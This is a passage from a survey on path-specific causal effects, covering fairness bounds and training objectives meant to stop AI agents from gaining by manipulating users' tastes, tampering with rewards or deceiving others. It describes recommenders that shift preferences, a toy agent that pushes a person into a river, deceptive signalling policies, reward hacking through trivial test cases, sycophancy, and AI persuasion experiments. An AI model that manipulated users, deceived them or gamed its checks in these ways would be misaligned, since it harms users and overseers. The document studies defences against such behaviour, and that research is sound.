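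Sarvet and Stensrud show that the same records support a simpler analysis. Treatment lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and raises it by as much among men who would avoid it. A doctor who knows what a man would choose can therefore treat only the first group and avoid all the harm, without considering what would have happened to the same man both with and without treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that whenever experimental data, with or without such records, establish that treatment harms some people, those data also identify a group, defined by something measurable, that does worse on average with treatment. The data determined the harm rate exactly in this example only because, strangely, every man who avoided the treatment would have died on it and every man who chose it would have died without it.

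This result makes harm limits unnecessary for detecting harm, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor should be cautious when the data don't rule out harm. Someone who thinks that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one has a reason to prefer a treatment whose worst-case harm is low. Scauda and colleagues find it very difficult to say whether doctors should withhold the treatment from the men in this example, but they consider it uncontroversial that women should get it first if there isn't enough for everybody. A reader who rejects the limit can still use their ranking to decide who gets the treatment first.

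The objection that nobody can confirm a violation applies less to limits on path effects, because the interval for a path effect can lie entirely above the limit. In the four-group example, news viewers gain at least 3 clicks each through tastes, so we could prove from the data that a policy for news viewers alone exceeds a limit of 2 per viewer.

### Bounds on path-specific fairness

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute such intervals for the effects of protected attributes along any set of paths. The method uses the fact that hidden factors can differ between users in countless ways but produce only a limited number of responses. If taste and ranking each have two values, a user's taste can respond to the ranking in four ways: always 0, always 1, 0 under the old ranking and 1 under the new, or the reverse. Users in the hidden-trait example are split evenly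 between the last two ways, while users in the population whose tastes never change are split evenly between the first two.

The unknowns are then the shares of people with each combination of responses across all the variables. The data impose linear equations on these shares, and the path-specific effect is a linear function of them, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest effects compatible with the data. Because the search covers every possible causal model with the given graph, the interval between these two effects is as narrow as the data and graph allow. It is a single value if the effect is identified.

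A prediction rule is fair if the whole interval is within a chosen tolerance and unfair if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the data don't determine whether the rule is fair. *PC-Fairness* sets the tolerance at 0.1. In simulated data without hidden common causes, the true path-specific effect was 0.179. An earlier method gave an interval of −0.26 to 0.27, which is inconclusive. The new interval was 0.177 to 0.184, so the rule was unfair.

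Hidden common causes made the method much less useful. In simulated data where all four variables shared a hidden common cause, the paper bounds the effect for four groups, each made up of people with the same recorded characteristics. The true effects were between −0.09 and 0.15, but every interval was 1 wide, for example from −0.45 to 0.55. Knowing only that the nested probability lies between 0 and 1 gives the same width, so the data did not narrow the intervals, and the verdict was undecided for every group.

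The results on real data were in between. The paper uses census records of 65,123 people to test whether predictions of income depend on sex, counting all paths together, in eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. At the tolerance of 0.1, the intervals show that the predictions are unfair for four groups and fair for one. They leave three groups undecided, compared with four under the earlier method.

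*PC-Fairness* measures unfairness with intervals but doesn't use them to learn fair rules. For future work, it suggests adjusting a rule's predictions to minimize both the prediction error and the largest path-specific effect compatible with the data. Each candidate adjustment changes the effect, so the method would have to find a new worst case for each one. The number of unknown shares also grows exponentially with the number of arrows into the variables, although the method needs these shares only for the variables that prevent identification.

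None of the papers on harm discussed here learns a policy under bounds on path-specific effects, though papers published after *PC-Fairness* may have combined the two lines of work. Combining them would be simple in principle for a single yes/no decision when the concern is the decision's own effect along a path. The analyst would use linear programming to compute the upper end of the interval for the path effect in each type of case, then use that value in the λ rule, as in the four-group example. But if the intervals are as wide as those that *PC-Fairness* found with hidden common causes, the only policies certain to comply with a strict bound will be ones that rarely depart from the reference action.

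## Agents trained to ignore effects that pass through people

A reinforcement learning agent learns its policy from rewards, so a recommender rewarded for every click may learn to shift its users' tastes even though nobody planned it. Farquhar and colleagues looked for a training objective that does not reward such shifts. They extend the idea of ignoring a path to an agent that takes a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next.

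### Delicate state

The usual remedy for bad behaviour is a better reward, but an operator who wanted to penalise bad changes in taste would first have to say which tastes are good. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

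They give several reasons why a state can be subtle. There may be no accepted ranking of its values, or it may be unethical to build one into a machine, as with political views. A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it. The reward may be clear but unenforceable. For example, if the delicate state is the hardware or code that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may also remove the penalty for altering it. The law may forbid anyone to try to influence a state, such as the market price of an asset. Or the designer may want a division of labour, just as judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

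Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not remove the agent's incentive to change it. An agent rewarded only for clicks, for example, can still increase its reward by shifting users' tastes.

The proposal is therefore to remove the agent's reason to influence the state. This makes the agent safe only if a third condition, stability, also holds, meaning that influence without a purpose is unlikely to do harm. The method therefore suits states that are manipulable but stable. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They also compare it to a computer system that makes users type a command in full before it deletes their files, which prevents accidents but does nothing against an attacker.

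### When an agent gains by controlling a variable

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks some variables as the agent's decisions and others as its utility. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before it acts. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Keep its decision as it is, but give some variable X the value it would have had under another decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, this replacement changes the expected utility:

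E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

Both averages are over cases in which the agent observes the same things before it acts.

In the earlier example, the new ranking gets 7.6 clicks per user, but would get only 5.2 if tastes were as they would be under the old ranking. The difference of 2.4 clicks is the indirect effect through tastes, measured with the new ranking in force. A recommender that maximizes clicks therefore has an instrumental control incentive on tastes. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) notes that such an incentive exists exactly when this kind of indirect effect is not zero.

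An earlier definition counted every variable that the agent would benefit from being able to set directly. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if no move could bring that about. The newer definition counts only variables that the agent's decision can change. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance but not on student illness, which affects the results but does not depend on the decision.

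Everitt and colleagues prove that an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. The diagram alone can therefore rule out the incentive, whatever the probabilities and utilities are, but it isn't enough to establish that the incentive exists or how strong it is.

Farquhar and colleagues interpret an agent without this incentive as one that does not intend to affect the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise account of the link to intention. By its definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Someone who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were guaranteed. He does not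 intend to destroy his neighbour's car, even if the same fire destroys it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. This is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive, so cutting the chain removes both the incentive and the intention.

An agent can have an incentive to shift users' tastes without intending to shift them. If users had the tastes that the new ranking produces, the old ranking would earn 4.4 clicks, which is less than the 7.6 that the new ranking earns. Guaranteeing the shift in tastes would therefore not make the old ranking as good as the new one. By this test, the recommender does not choose the new ranking in order to shift tastes, although the shift earns it 2.4 clicks.

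### Holding the delicate state to its default course

At each step t the environment has a robust part S_t, for which the designer can write a reward, and a delicate part Z_t. The action A_t and both parts of the state affect both parts at the next step, and rewards can depend on all of them. To score an action a at step t, the designer

1. picks a default action ā and a policy π for all later steps, which is the policy the agent currently expects to follow;
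2. works out the values that the delicate state would take at every later step if the agent took ā now;
3. works out the robust state and the rewards if the agent took a now, with the delicate state overwritten at every later step by the values from step 2;
4. adds up the rewards.

In nested counterfactual notation, the resulting path-specific objective is U(a, Z(ā)), the total reward under action a with the delicate state Z as it would be under ā.

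The objective follows from Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect when the arrows into the delicate state from the action and the robust state are excluded. The delicate state then takes its default value at every step, so the path-specific effect of a is U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā). Since U(ā) is the same for every a, the action with the largest effect also has the highest score.

The incentive disappears because the values from step 2 do not depend on a, so replacing them with the values they would have under another decision changes nothing. In the diagram of the world that the objective describes, no arrow leads from the agent's action to the delicate state. The new ranking would score 5.2 clicks whether it shifted the tastes of every user or of none. For a single decision, an agent with this objective follows the policy that ignores the path, which corresponds to a penalty weight of one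 on the effect through tastes.

The agent still takes the delicate state into account. It observes Z_t, and the calculation starts from that value, so if tastes change for some other reason, the recommender serves the new tastes. An agent with a path-specific objective gains nothing by causing or preventing a change, whereas an agent trained to leave part of its surroundings unchanged would have a reason to prevent changes that other people cause.

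The theory of incentives covers one agent making one decision, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games (2023)* lists the case of several agents and several decisions as future work. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this limit by treating each action in turn as the only decision, with π choosing the later actions.

### Why experiments do not identify the objective

When effects last only one step, the action affects the robust state and the delicate state through separate arrows, and neither state has time to influence the other. With more steps, the robust state becomes a recanting witness.

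Suppose that a ranking affects how often people visit, a robust variable, and that frequent visits shift their tastes. Visits then affect later clicks along a permitted path, because people who visit more click more, and along an excluded path, through tastes. To score the new ranking, the operator needs each person's visits under the new ranking for the permitted path and the same person's visits under the old ranking for the excluded path. As with pneumonia in the AZT example, no trial measures how these two visit counts are related.

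The HIV study described earlier avoided this problem over two decisions by letting a drug change later adherence through the patient's health, so that every variable took a single value. The same choice here would keep the arrow from visits to tastes, but the agent could then still gain by shifting tastes indirectly, through more visits. To remove this incentive completely, the designer has to cut that arrow too, and the objective is then no longer identified.

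This difficulty does not arise in a simulator, because the designer can replay the same random events with a different action and see both values. Outside a simulator, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that further assumptions might identify the objective or at least bound it. Mostly, though, they accept an approximation, arguing that the incentive disappears even if the approximation is poor.

### Three substitutes for the default course

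The approximation is in step 2, where the designer uses an estimate in place of the true default course of the delicate state. The last column applies each estimate to the ranking example, using an invented figure for the assumed drift and assuming that nobody's tastes have shifted at the start.

| Substitute | What the designer must know | Share of users with shifted tastes | Score of the new ranking |
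|---|---|---|---|
| Course under a trusted default policy | How the whole system would respond to that policy | 20% (old ranking) | 5.2 |
| Assumed natural drift | How the state usually changes from one step to the next | 10% | 4.6 |
| Frozen state | The state now, and that it would change little | 0% | 4.0 |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the default policy the most principled choice and regard the other two as heuristics. If the designer instead uses the effect that the agent's own policy would actually have on tastes, the objective becomes the ordinary one again, and the new ranking scores 7.6.

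A wrong estimate of how many users' tastes shift by themselves can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose a third ranking gets 3 clicks from users whose tastes haven't shifted and 12 from those whose tastes have. With the correct share of 20 percent, it scores 4.8 and the new ranking scores 5.2, so the agent chooses the new ranking. If the designer wrongly assumes a share of 50 percent, the third ranking scores 7.5 and the new one 7.0. The agent then chooses the third ranking, which suits tastes that most users don't have, but it still gains nothing by shifting users' tastes.

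This protection works only if the estimate uses nothing that the action influences. An operator who estimated the natural drift by watching current users, whose tastes the recommender is already shifting, would restore the incentive. The estimate should also not depend on the policy being learned, because otherwise the standard proofs that the learning algorithm settles on a best policy do not apply.

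### Pushing someone into the river

The first experiment in the paper is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way always works but is slow, so the reward is only 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and choosing it does nothing while they are there. The agent can also push the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself but opens the short way.

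The delicate state is the person's position. A standard agent barges and then takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person stayed in their current position on the path. Under that assumption, no plan, including the short way, gets a higher reward than the 1 from the long way.

The paper also tests an agent that takes a random action with probability 0.1 at each step. It sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. From then on the frozen position is the river, so the short way is worth 10 and the agent takes it. The last column of the table gives the return with 11 subtracted for barging. The designers treat this as the correct measure but assume they don't have it during training.

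| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Path-specific return | Return with a penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | – | −1 |
| Path-specific, no mistakes | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with mistakes | Takes the long way, or the short way if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The figures for the error-prone agent are consistent with it barging by accident and then taking the short way in about 4.8 percent of runs. Its ordinary return is then 1 + 9 × 0.048 = 1.43. A run with an accident scores 10 − 11 = −1 on the corrected measure instead of 1, so the average is 1 − 2 × 0.048 = 0.90. An agent that always took the long way, even after an accident, would score 1 − 11 × 0.048 = 0.47. Farquhar and colleagues count taking the short way after an accident as an advantage of the method, since the agent adapts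 to what has happened without having tried to cause it.

The game illustrates how the method works, but a designer could simply penalize barging here. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

### Recommendations and drifting tastes

The second experiment uses a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the simulation draws some users, with more loyal types more likely to appear, and a small neural network picks an article type for each. A user clicks with a probability that depends on their preference for that article type. A click makes the user's type more loyal, and users become more interested in whatever the network shows them.

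Each network learns to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the simulation also replaces the worst networks with copies of the best, which creates an incentive to shift users' tastes. A network whose users have become loyal and predictable scores well and gets copied, so the process favours networks that make users that way, even though no single prediction is chosen for that effect.

Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they think an operator may build loyalty through good service but should not try to change what people like. When they score networks to decide which ones to copy, they hold the preferences to a default course. They test all three substitutes: the preferences at the start, the preferences that would have resulted from random recommendations, and an assumed drift in which each user comes to like their favourite topic slightly more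 at each step.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, though the random-recommendation baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

Preferences still drifted. They drifted somewhat even when the program recommended articles at random, because the simulated users come to like what they see. Accurate recommendations increase the drift, since a program that accurately predicts a user's favourite topic shows it more often. The simulation therefore violates the stability condition by design, and removing the incentive removes only the drift that the incentive caused.

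The experiment also includes an earlier remedy by Krueger and colleagues, which moves the networks between separate groups of users so that no network benefits from the users it has changed. At first these networks learned more slowly and users' preferences drifted less, but later the networks became more accurate than the others and preferences drifted more. Measuring drift only early in training would have made the remedy look better than it was.

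### Earlier proposals as special cases

Several researchers had already proposed ways to stop agents from gaining by influencing things they shouldn't. Many of these proposals address reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by altering whatever computes it. Farquhar and colleagues show that most of the proposals fit one scheme and differ only in what they treat as delicate and what they substitute for it.

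| Proposal | Delicate state | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | The preferences recorded at the start |
| Current reward function | The agent's reward function | The reward function as it is now |
| Counterfactual reward | The agent's reward function | The reward function that would have resulted from a default policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that gives the reward | Its response to another action, drawn from the same policy |
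| Moving networks between groups of users | The users' state | The state of users whom the network has not been influencing |

The frozen preference model comes from Everitt and colleagues, who suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. The recommender still has an incentive to find content that people like, but it gains nothing by changing their opinions. They warn that the model must predict what users would click with their original opinions. If its training data come from people who have just read a series of posts, its predictions include the effect of those posts. They suggest training the model on how many clicks each post gets when offered on its own.

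Some proposals fit the scheme only loosely. Decoupled approval uses the agent's current policy as the default. The convergence condition rules this out, so decoupled approval needs its own convergence proof. Moving networks between groups weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because each network returns to the same users after a fixed number of steps.

The scheme also exposes an unstated assumption in the earlier proposals. Each removes the agent's reason to influence something, so each is safe only if that thing is stable. A reward function on an isolated computer is plausibly stable, since random behaviour is unlikely to rewrite the code. The stability of preferences is more doubtful, as the results with simulated users showed.

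Freezing preferences can also keep people in preferences they would otherwise lose. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories until a program turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the program learns and serves Bob's preferences from before the change, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns them, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever, even though he would change back if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best policy is to do nothing.

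In the barging game, the designer resets the frozen state to its current value at each decision, which reduces the problem. A recommender built this way would serve Bob's new tastes if he lost interest in conspiracies for some other reason. But while he is still interested, it would evaluate every plan by his current tastes, so it would have no incentive to let him lose them.

### Tests on deception

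*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the path-specific objective to an agent that might deceive another. It uses Ward and co-authors' definition, under which an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the agent does not share that belief. It treats the other agent's decision as the delicate state, and training removes the arrow from the first agent's action to that decision.

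In one game a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this move decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 if its move suits its type (defend if strong, retreat if weak). Since most signallers are strong, the opponent's best policy is to attack only those that retreat. Ordinary training then produces a weak signaller that defends to pass for a strong one. With the arrow removed, only the point for the suitable move depends on the signaller's action, so a weak signaller retreats. The honest policy earns slightly less on average than the deceptive one, 2.8 points compared with 2.9.

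The agent is honest here because the move that suits each type happens to reveal that type. If weak signallers also got their extra point for defending, the same training would make them defend. The opponent would be misled as before, though the signaller would no longer intend it.

In the other game, one agent knows a number and sends a signal to a second agent, which has to guess the number. The first agent usually gains when the guess is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. It can affect its score only by influencing the guess, so with the arrow removed it learns nothing, and its signals are useless to the second agent. The objective removes the incentive for honest reports as well as lies, because both work by influencing the second agent's decision.

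Sahbane and colleagues compare this with shielding, in which a monitor tests each candidate policy against the definition of deception and rejects those that fail. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and the monitor checks every situation, which is feasible only in very small games. Shielding also needs a usable definition of the forbidden behaviour, whereas the path-specific objective is meant for cases where nobody can supply one. Both games last a single step and the opponent's policy is fixed, so neither tests the method where the path-specific objective is hard to compute.

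The definition of intention suggests a way to examine a trained system from outside. Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome and check whether the system's behaviour changes. When a user asked the language model GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended to get an ambulance called. An operator could test a recommender the same way, by guaranteeing a shift in tastes and checking whether the recommendations change.

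The test can mislead. In another of their cases, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

### Related designs from 2025 and 2026

More recent work uses the same reasoning about incentives without the path-specific objective. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The reward for an action does not depend on what happens later. They prove that an ordinarily trained agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while their agent has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's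 approval.

This method cuts off effects through every later state, so the designer doesn't have to decide which parts of the environment are delicate or predict how those parts would have behaved by default. In one test, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial test cases. The agent trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did much better on high-quality tests it had not seen. However, the agent does not learn good long-term strategies that the overseer fails to recognize as good. It also still has an incentive to influence the overseer, because it gains when the overseer thinks well of its actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that the method therefore can't stop an agent from telling users what they want to hear within a single reply.

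*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor (2026)* applies a similar restriction to a system that only answers questions. Nothing in training may reward or select a version of the predictor for the later effects of its answers. The restriction covers the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. The simulated recommender shows why the selection rule matters, because the incentive there came from copying the best networks, not from updating each one.

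*Resist and Update (2026)* blocks influence in the opposite direction, from people to the system, by intervening inside a language model. A model under pressure from a user may give an answer it would not otherwise give. The method locates the internal variables that carry the model's answer, confidence and caveats, and sets them towards the values they would have had without the pressure. New evidence can still change the answer. This has the form of a nested counterfactual, but here the operator can actually hold the mediators at their reference values because they are variables in a program, not a person's tastes. The effect appeared in three families of models and carried over to a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The method requires a second run of the model, without the pressure, to obtain the reference values. A version that needs only one run loses part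 of the effect.

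## How far a path constraint models an agent barred from influencing people

A doctor who ignores adherence when comparing drugs and a designer who trains a recommender to ignore changes in its users' tastes use the same formula. Both limit an effect of the decision itself, not of a person's race or sex. The doctor ignores adherence because it obscures how well the drugs work, and nobody suspects doctors of choosing drugs to make patients skip doses. The designer ignores changes in taste because a program rewarded for clicks may learn to cause them, so the program can exploit any mistake in the formula.

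### How an agent differs from a clinic

In the Nigerian HIV study, the rules covered two decisions six months apart, and the analysts fitted them to finished records. A recommender makes many decisions a day, and its operator may keep retraining it on the responses of people it has already influenced.

In medicine, an analyst also knows roughly which variables lie between a drug and a patient's CD4 count. No comparable list exists of the ways a message can act on a person, and a path constraint permits every way that the designer leaves out. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose user likes either comedy or drama and watches anything that suits this taste or is addictive. The program receives a reward of 1 when the user watches, so matching the user's taste and serving addictive content are equally good policies. Neither changes the user's taste, so forbidding gains through changes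 in taste doesn't rule out the addictive policy. The graph has no variable for the user's weakness for addictive content, which that policy exploits.

The clinic can check adherence against pharmacy records, but there are no such records of tastes and beliefs. A designer has to ask people about them or infer them from behaviour, and inferring them requires an assumption about how tastes produce clicks.

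The reference action is also simpler to find in the clinic, because the easier regimen is a real treatment that patients in the records took. For a recommender that everybody already uses, there are no records of what people's tastes would be without it. The designer has to choose a substitute reference action, and the users whose tastes are at stake usually have no say.

### Three readings of "do not influence people"

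In the barging game, pushing the person into the river earns 10 points, all through the push's effect on the person's position. An agent with the path-specific objective therefore takes the long way and earns 1 point.

If the designer instead allows an average path effect of 1 point, the best policy pushes the person into the river in one run out of ten and earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Under the λ rule, the agent is indifferent between the two plans when the penalty is 0.9 for each point gained through the person. The path-specific objective uses a penalty of 1. An operator might tolerate a few extra clicks from changed tastes, but here the same kind of allowance lets the agent push the person into the river in a tenth of runs.

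The game can be extended with a cart that reaches the ice cream in time for a reward of 2, wherever the person is, but knocks the person into the river on the way. In a variant, the person would slow the cart by staying on the path, so the reward is 2 with the person on the path and 5 with the person in the river.

| Plan | Reward if the person stayed on the path | Actual reward | Reward gained through the person | Person ends up in the river |
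|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Barge, then short way | 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Cart that the person would slow down | 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Cart that the person would not slow down | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

Under the path-specific objective, the agent compares plans by the first column of rewards. It rejects barging but prefers either cart to the long way, so it knocks the person into the river in every run. This matches a rule against using people as a means, because the agent would take the cart even if the person's position made no difference to its reward.

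A bound of zero on the reward gained through the person also rejects the cart that the person would slow down, because 3 of its 5 points depend on the person being in the river. This matches a rule against profiting from influence, whatever the agent's reason for choosing the action. The bound still permits the other cart, which earns 2 whether or not the person is in the river. If that cart is the one on offer and the bound is 1, the best policy barges in one run out of ten and takes the cart in the rest. It earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the person ends up in the river every time.

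Only a limit on the person's own state forbids both carts, so it is the right formulation for someone who doesn't want the agent to influence people at all. But a limit above zero does not restrict the agent's motive. If the person may end up in the river in at most 10 percent of runs, the agent uses this allowance for barging, which earns 9 points more than the long way. The cart that the person would not slow down earns only 1 point more than the long way. A designer who objects to both the motive and the result needs both the path-specific objective and the limit on the state.

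The difference between the readings resembles a legal distinction that Ward and colleagues mention. Direct intent, which their definition captures, covers only the outcomes a person wants, while indirect intent also covers the almost certain side effects of getting them. A designer who would blame the agent for a collision it could foresee will find the path-specific objective too weak. Farquhar and colleagues call such results incentivized side-effects. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting, given the user's present view of the world, also happens to radicalize the user. An agent that ignores the path through the user's beliefs would still show that content.

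### How much one conversation changes

An agent that never changed anyone's beliefs couldn't answer a question usefully, so a designer who wants to limit influence on beliefs has to decide how large a change is acceptable and what to compare it with.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes in experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a language model instructed to persuade by giving information. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

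Randomly recruited laypeople moved opinions by 4.7 points relative to the control group, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the language models by about 13. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

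Most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may talk to AI systems many times, and that nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

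In these results, whether a model satisfies the constraint depends on the reference and on when opinions are measured. Suppose a designer caps the change in a user's opinion at 5 points. A model that moves opinions 12.9 points more than a neutral conversation breaks the cap if that conversation is the reference. It complies if the reference is a conversation with an elite debater, because the difference is then 4.6 points. It also complies with either reference if the designer measures opinions ten months later.

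Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions. The persuasion experiments show that political opinions are easy to change deliberately, at least for a while and among paid participants who agreed to talk to a stranger. This doesn't refute the suggestion, because stability concerns influence that isn't deliberate, and the models in these experiments had instructions to persuade.

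A designer might want to permit influence through true information and forbid influence through falsehoods, but users' reactions would not show which path the influence took. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (correlation 0.05). The researchers could tell true claims from false ones only by checking them with an automated web search.

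An operator can also limit influence more crudely, without measuring anyone's beliefs, by restricting the length and speed of the agent's replies. The models wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held a model to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

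### Penalizing a change in preferences

A recommender's operator can also train the system to avoid changing people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use records of what users saw and chose to train a model that predicts how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then choose some "safe shifts", developments they trust not to be especially harmful. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start, and in another, they develop as they would under random recommendations.

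The training objective adds up three scores for the items that users choose:

- how much users value the items with the preferences they actually have;
- how much they would value the same items with their initial preferences;
- how much they would value them with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

The last two scores resemble the nested quantity Y(a, M(a')), and giving all three the same weight resembles the λ rule with λ at two thirds. But users still choose the items according to their changed preferences. The recommender therefore scores better if it keeps preferences close to the reference, so it has an incentive to control them, and the path-specific objective is designed to remove that incentive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that a system which optimized only closeness to the initial preferences would try to keep people from changing.

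They tested the method on simulated users. A short-sighted recommender maximized immediate engagement, and a long-term one maximized engagement over ten steps.

| Recommender | Value by actual preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
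| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to preferences that were easier to satisfy. By their original preferences, the items it led them to choose were worth nothing. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 percent. The short-sighted recommender without a penalty pulled preferences in the same direction, though less strongly, so removing long-term planning did not end the influence. The researchers had designed the simulation so that changing preferences would increase engagement, and the size of the effects is weak evidence about real users.

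Every method of this kind has to choose whether to use the user's judgement from before the change or after it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by all the preferences a person might come to have.

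Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of a program that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Doing so loses 100 points at the first step, when he dislikes them, and earns 100 at each later step, when he has become a believer. If there are more than two steps, a program that counts Bob's preferences at each moment will therefore convert him, while one that keeps to his original preferences will not. The numbers could be identical for piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves, yet many people would want the program to persist with those. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine which policy is right. Choosing the reference course for a person's tastes means deciding which of the person's possible preferences the agent should serve.

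### An agent that searches for errors in the constraint

A limit on influence relies on an estimate of that influence, and training favours actions that score well under the estimate. If the estimate misses one action's influence but includes another's, the first scores better even when both are equally influential. A more thorough search is more likely to select an action whose influence the estimate misses.

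Errors of the same frequency in the estimated effect through tastes matter far more when an agent has more messages to choose from. Suppose the estimate is correct for 99 messages in 100 and zero for the other, whose true effect is 5 clicks. A policy that chooses among five messages has a 5 percent chance of having such a message available, while an agent that can write 1,000 different messages almost certainly has one. If the messages are otherwise equally good and the limit on this effect is 0.5 clicks, an agent that maximizes clicks will choose the message with the hidden effect.

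Clinical policies mostly avoid this problem because they choose from a short list of treatments, and because doctors can test the chosen rule in a new trial, whose errors don't depend on how the rule was selected. The implausibly high two-decision estimates in the Nigerian study suggest that they don't avoid it completely.

A designer could respond by adding a safety margin, which works well against random noise. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of five averages 1.2 standard deviations, the largest of a thousand 3.2 and the largest of a million 4.9. The necessary margin therefore grows slowly with the number of errors, although a constraint that must hold in the worst case can already reduce the policy's performance substantially. But the designer can't calculate a margin for an influence that the estimate leaves out entirely, because its size is unknown.

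The path-specific objective offers a better defence because it doesn't reward the agent for changing people's tastes, even if the designer misestimates how those tastes would change by default. However, the designer still has to list what belongs to the delicate state. If the list includes tastes but not moods, the agent can gain by changing moods, and training will push it to influence whatever the list omits.

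The simulated recommenders provide some evidence against the argument. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also trained recommenders on their learned model of users, without access to the true simulated preferences. For the penalized recommender, the model estimated the sum of the three scores at 15.15 and the true figure was 15.52, so training against the estimate had not exploited its errors. For the recommender without a penalty, the estimate was 7.17 and the true figure was 3.36, perhaps because that recommender moved users to preferences that the data rarely covered. But these recommenders chose among only six kinds of recommendation lists, so they had few options, as a clinic does.

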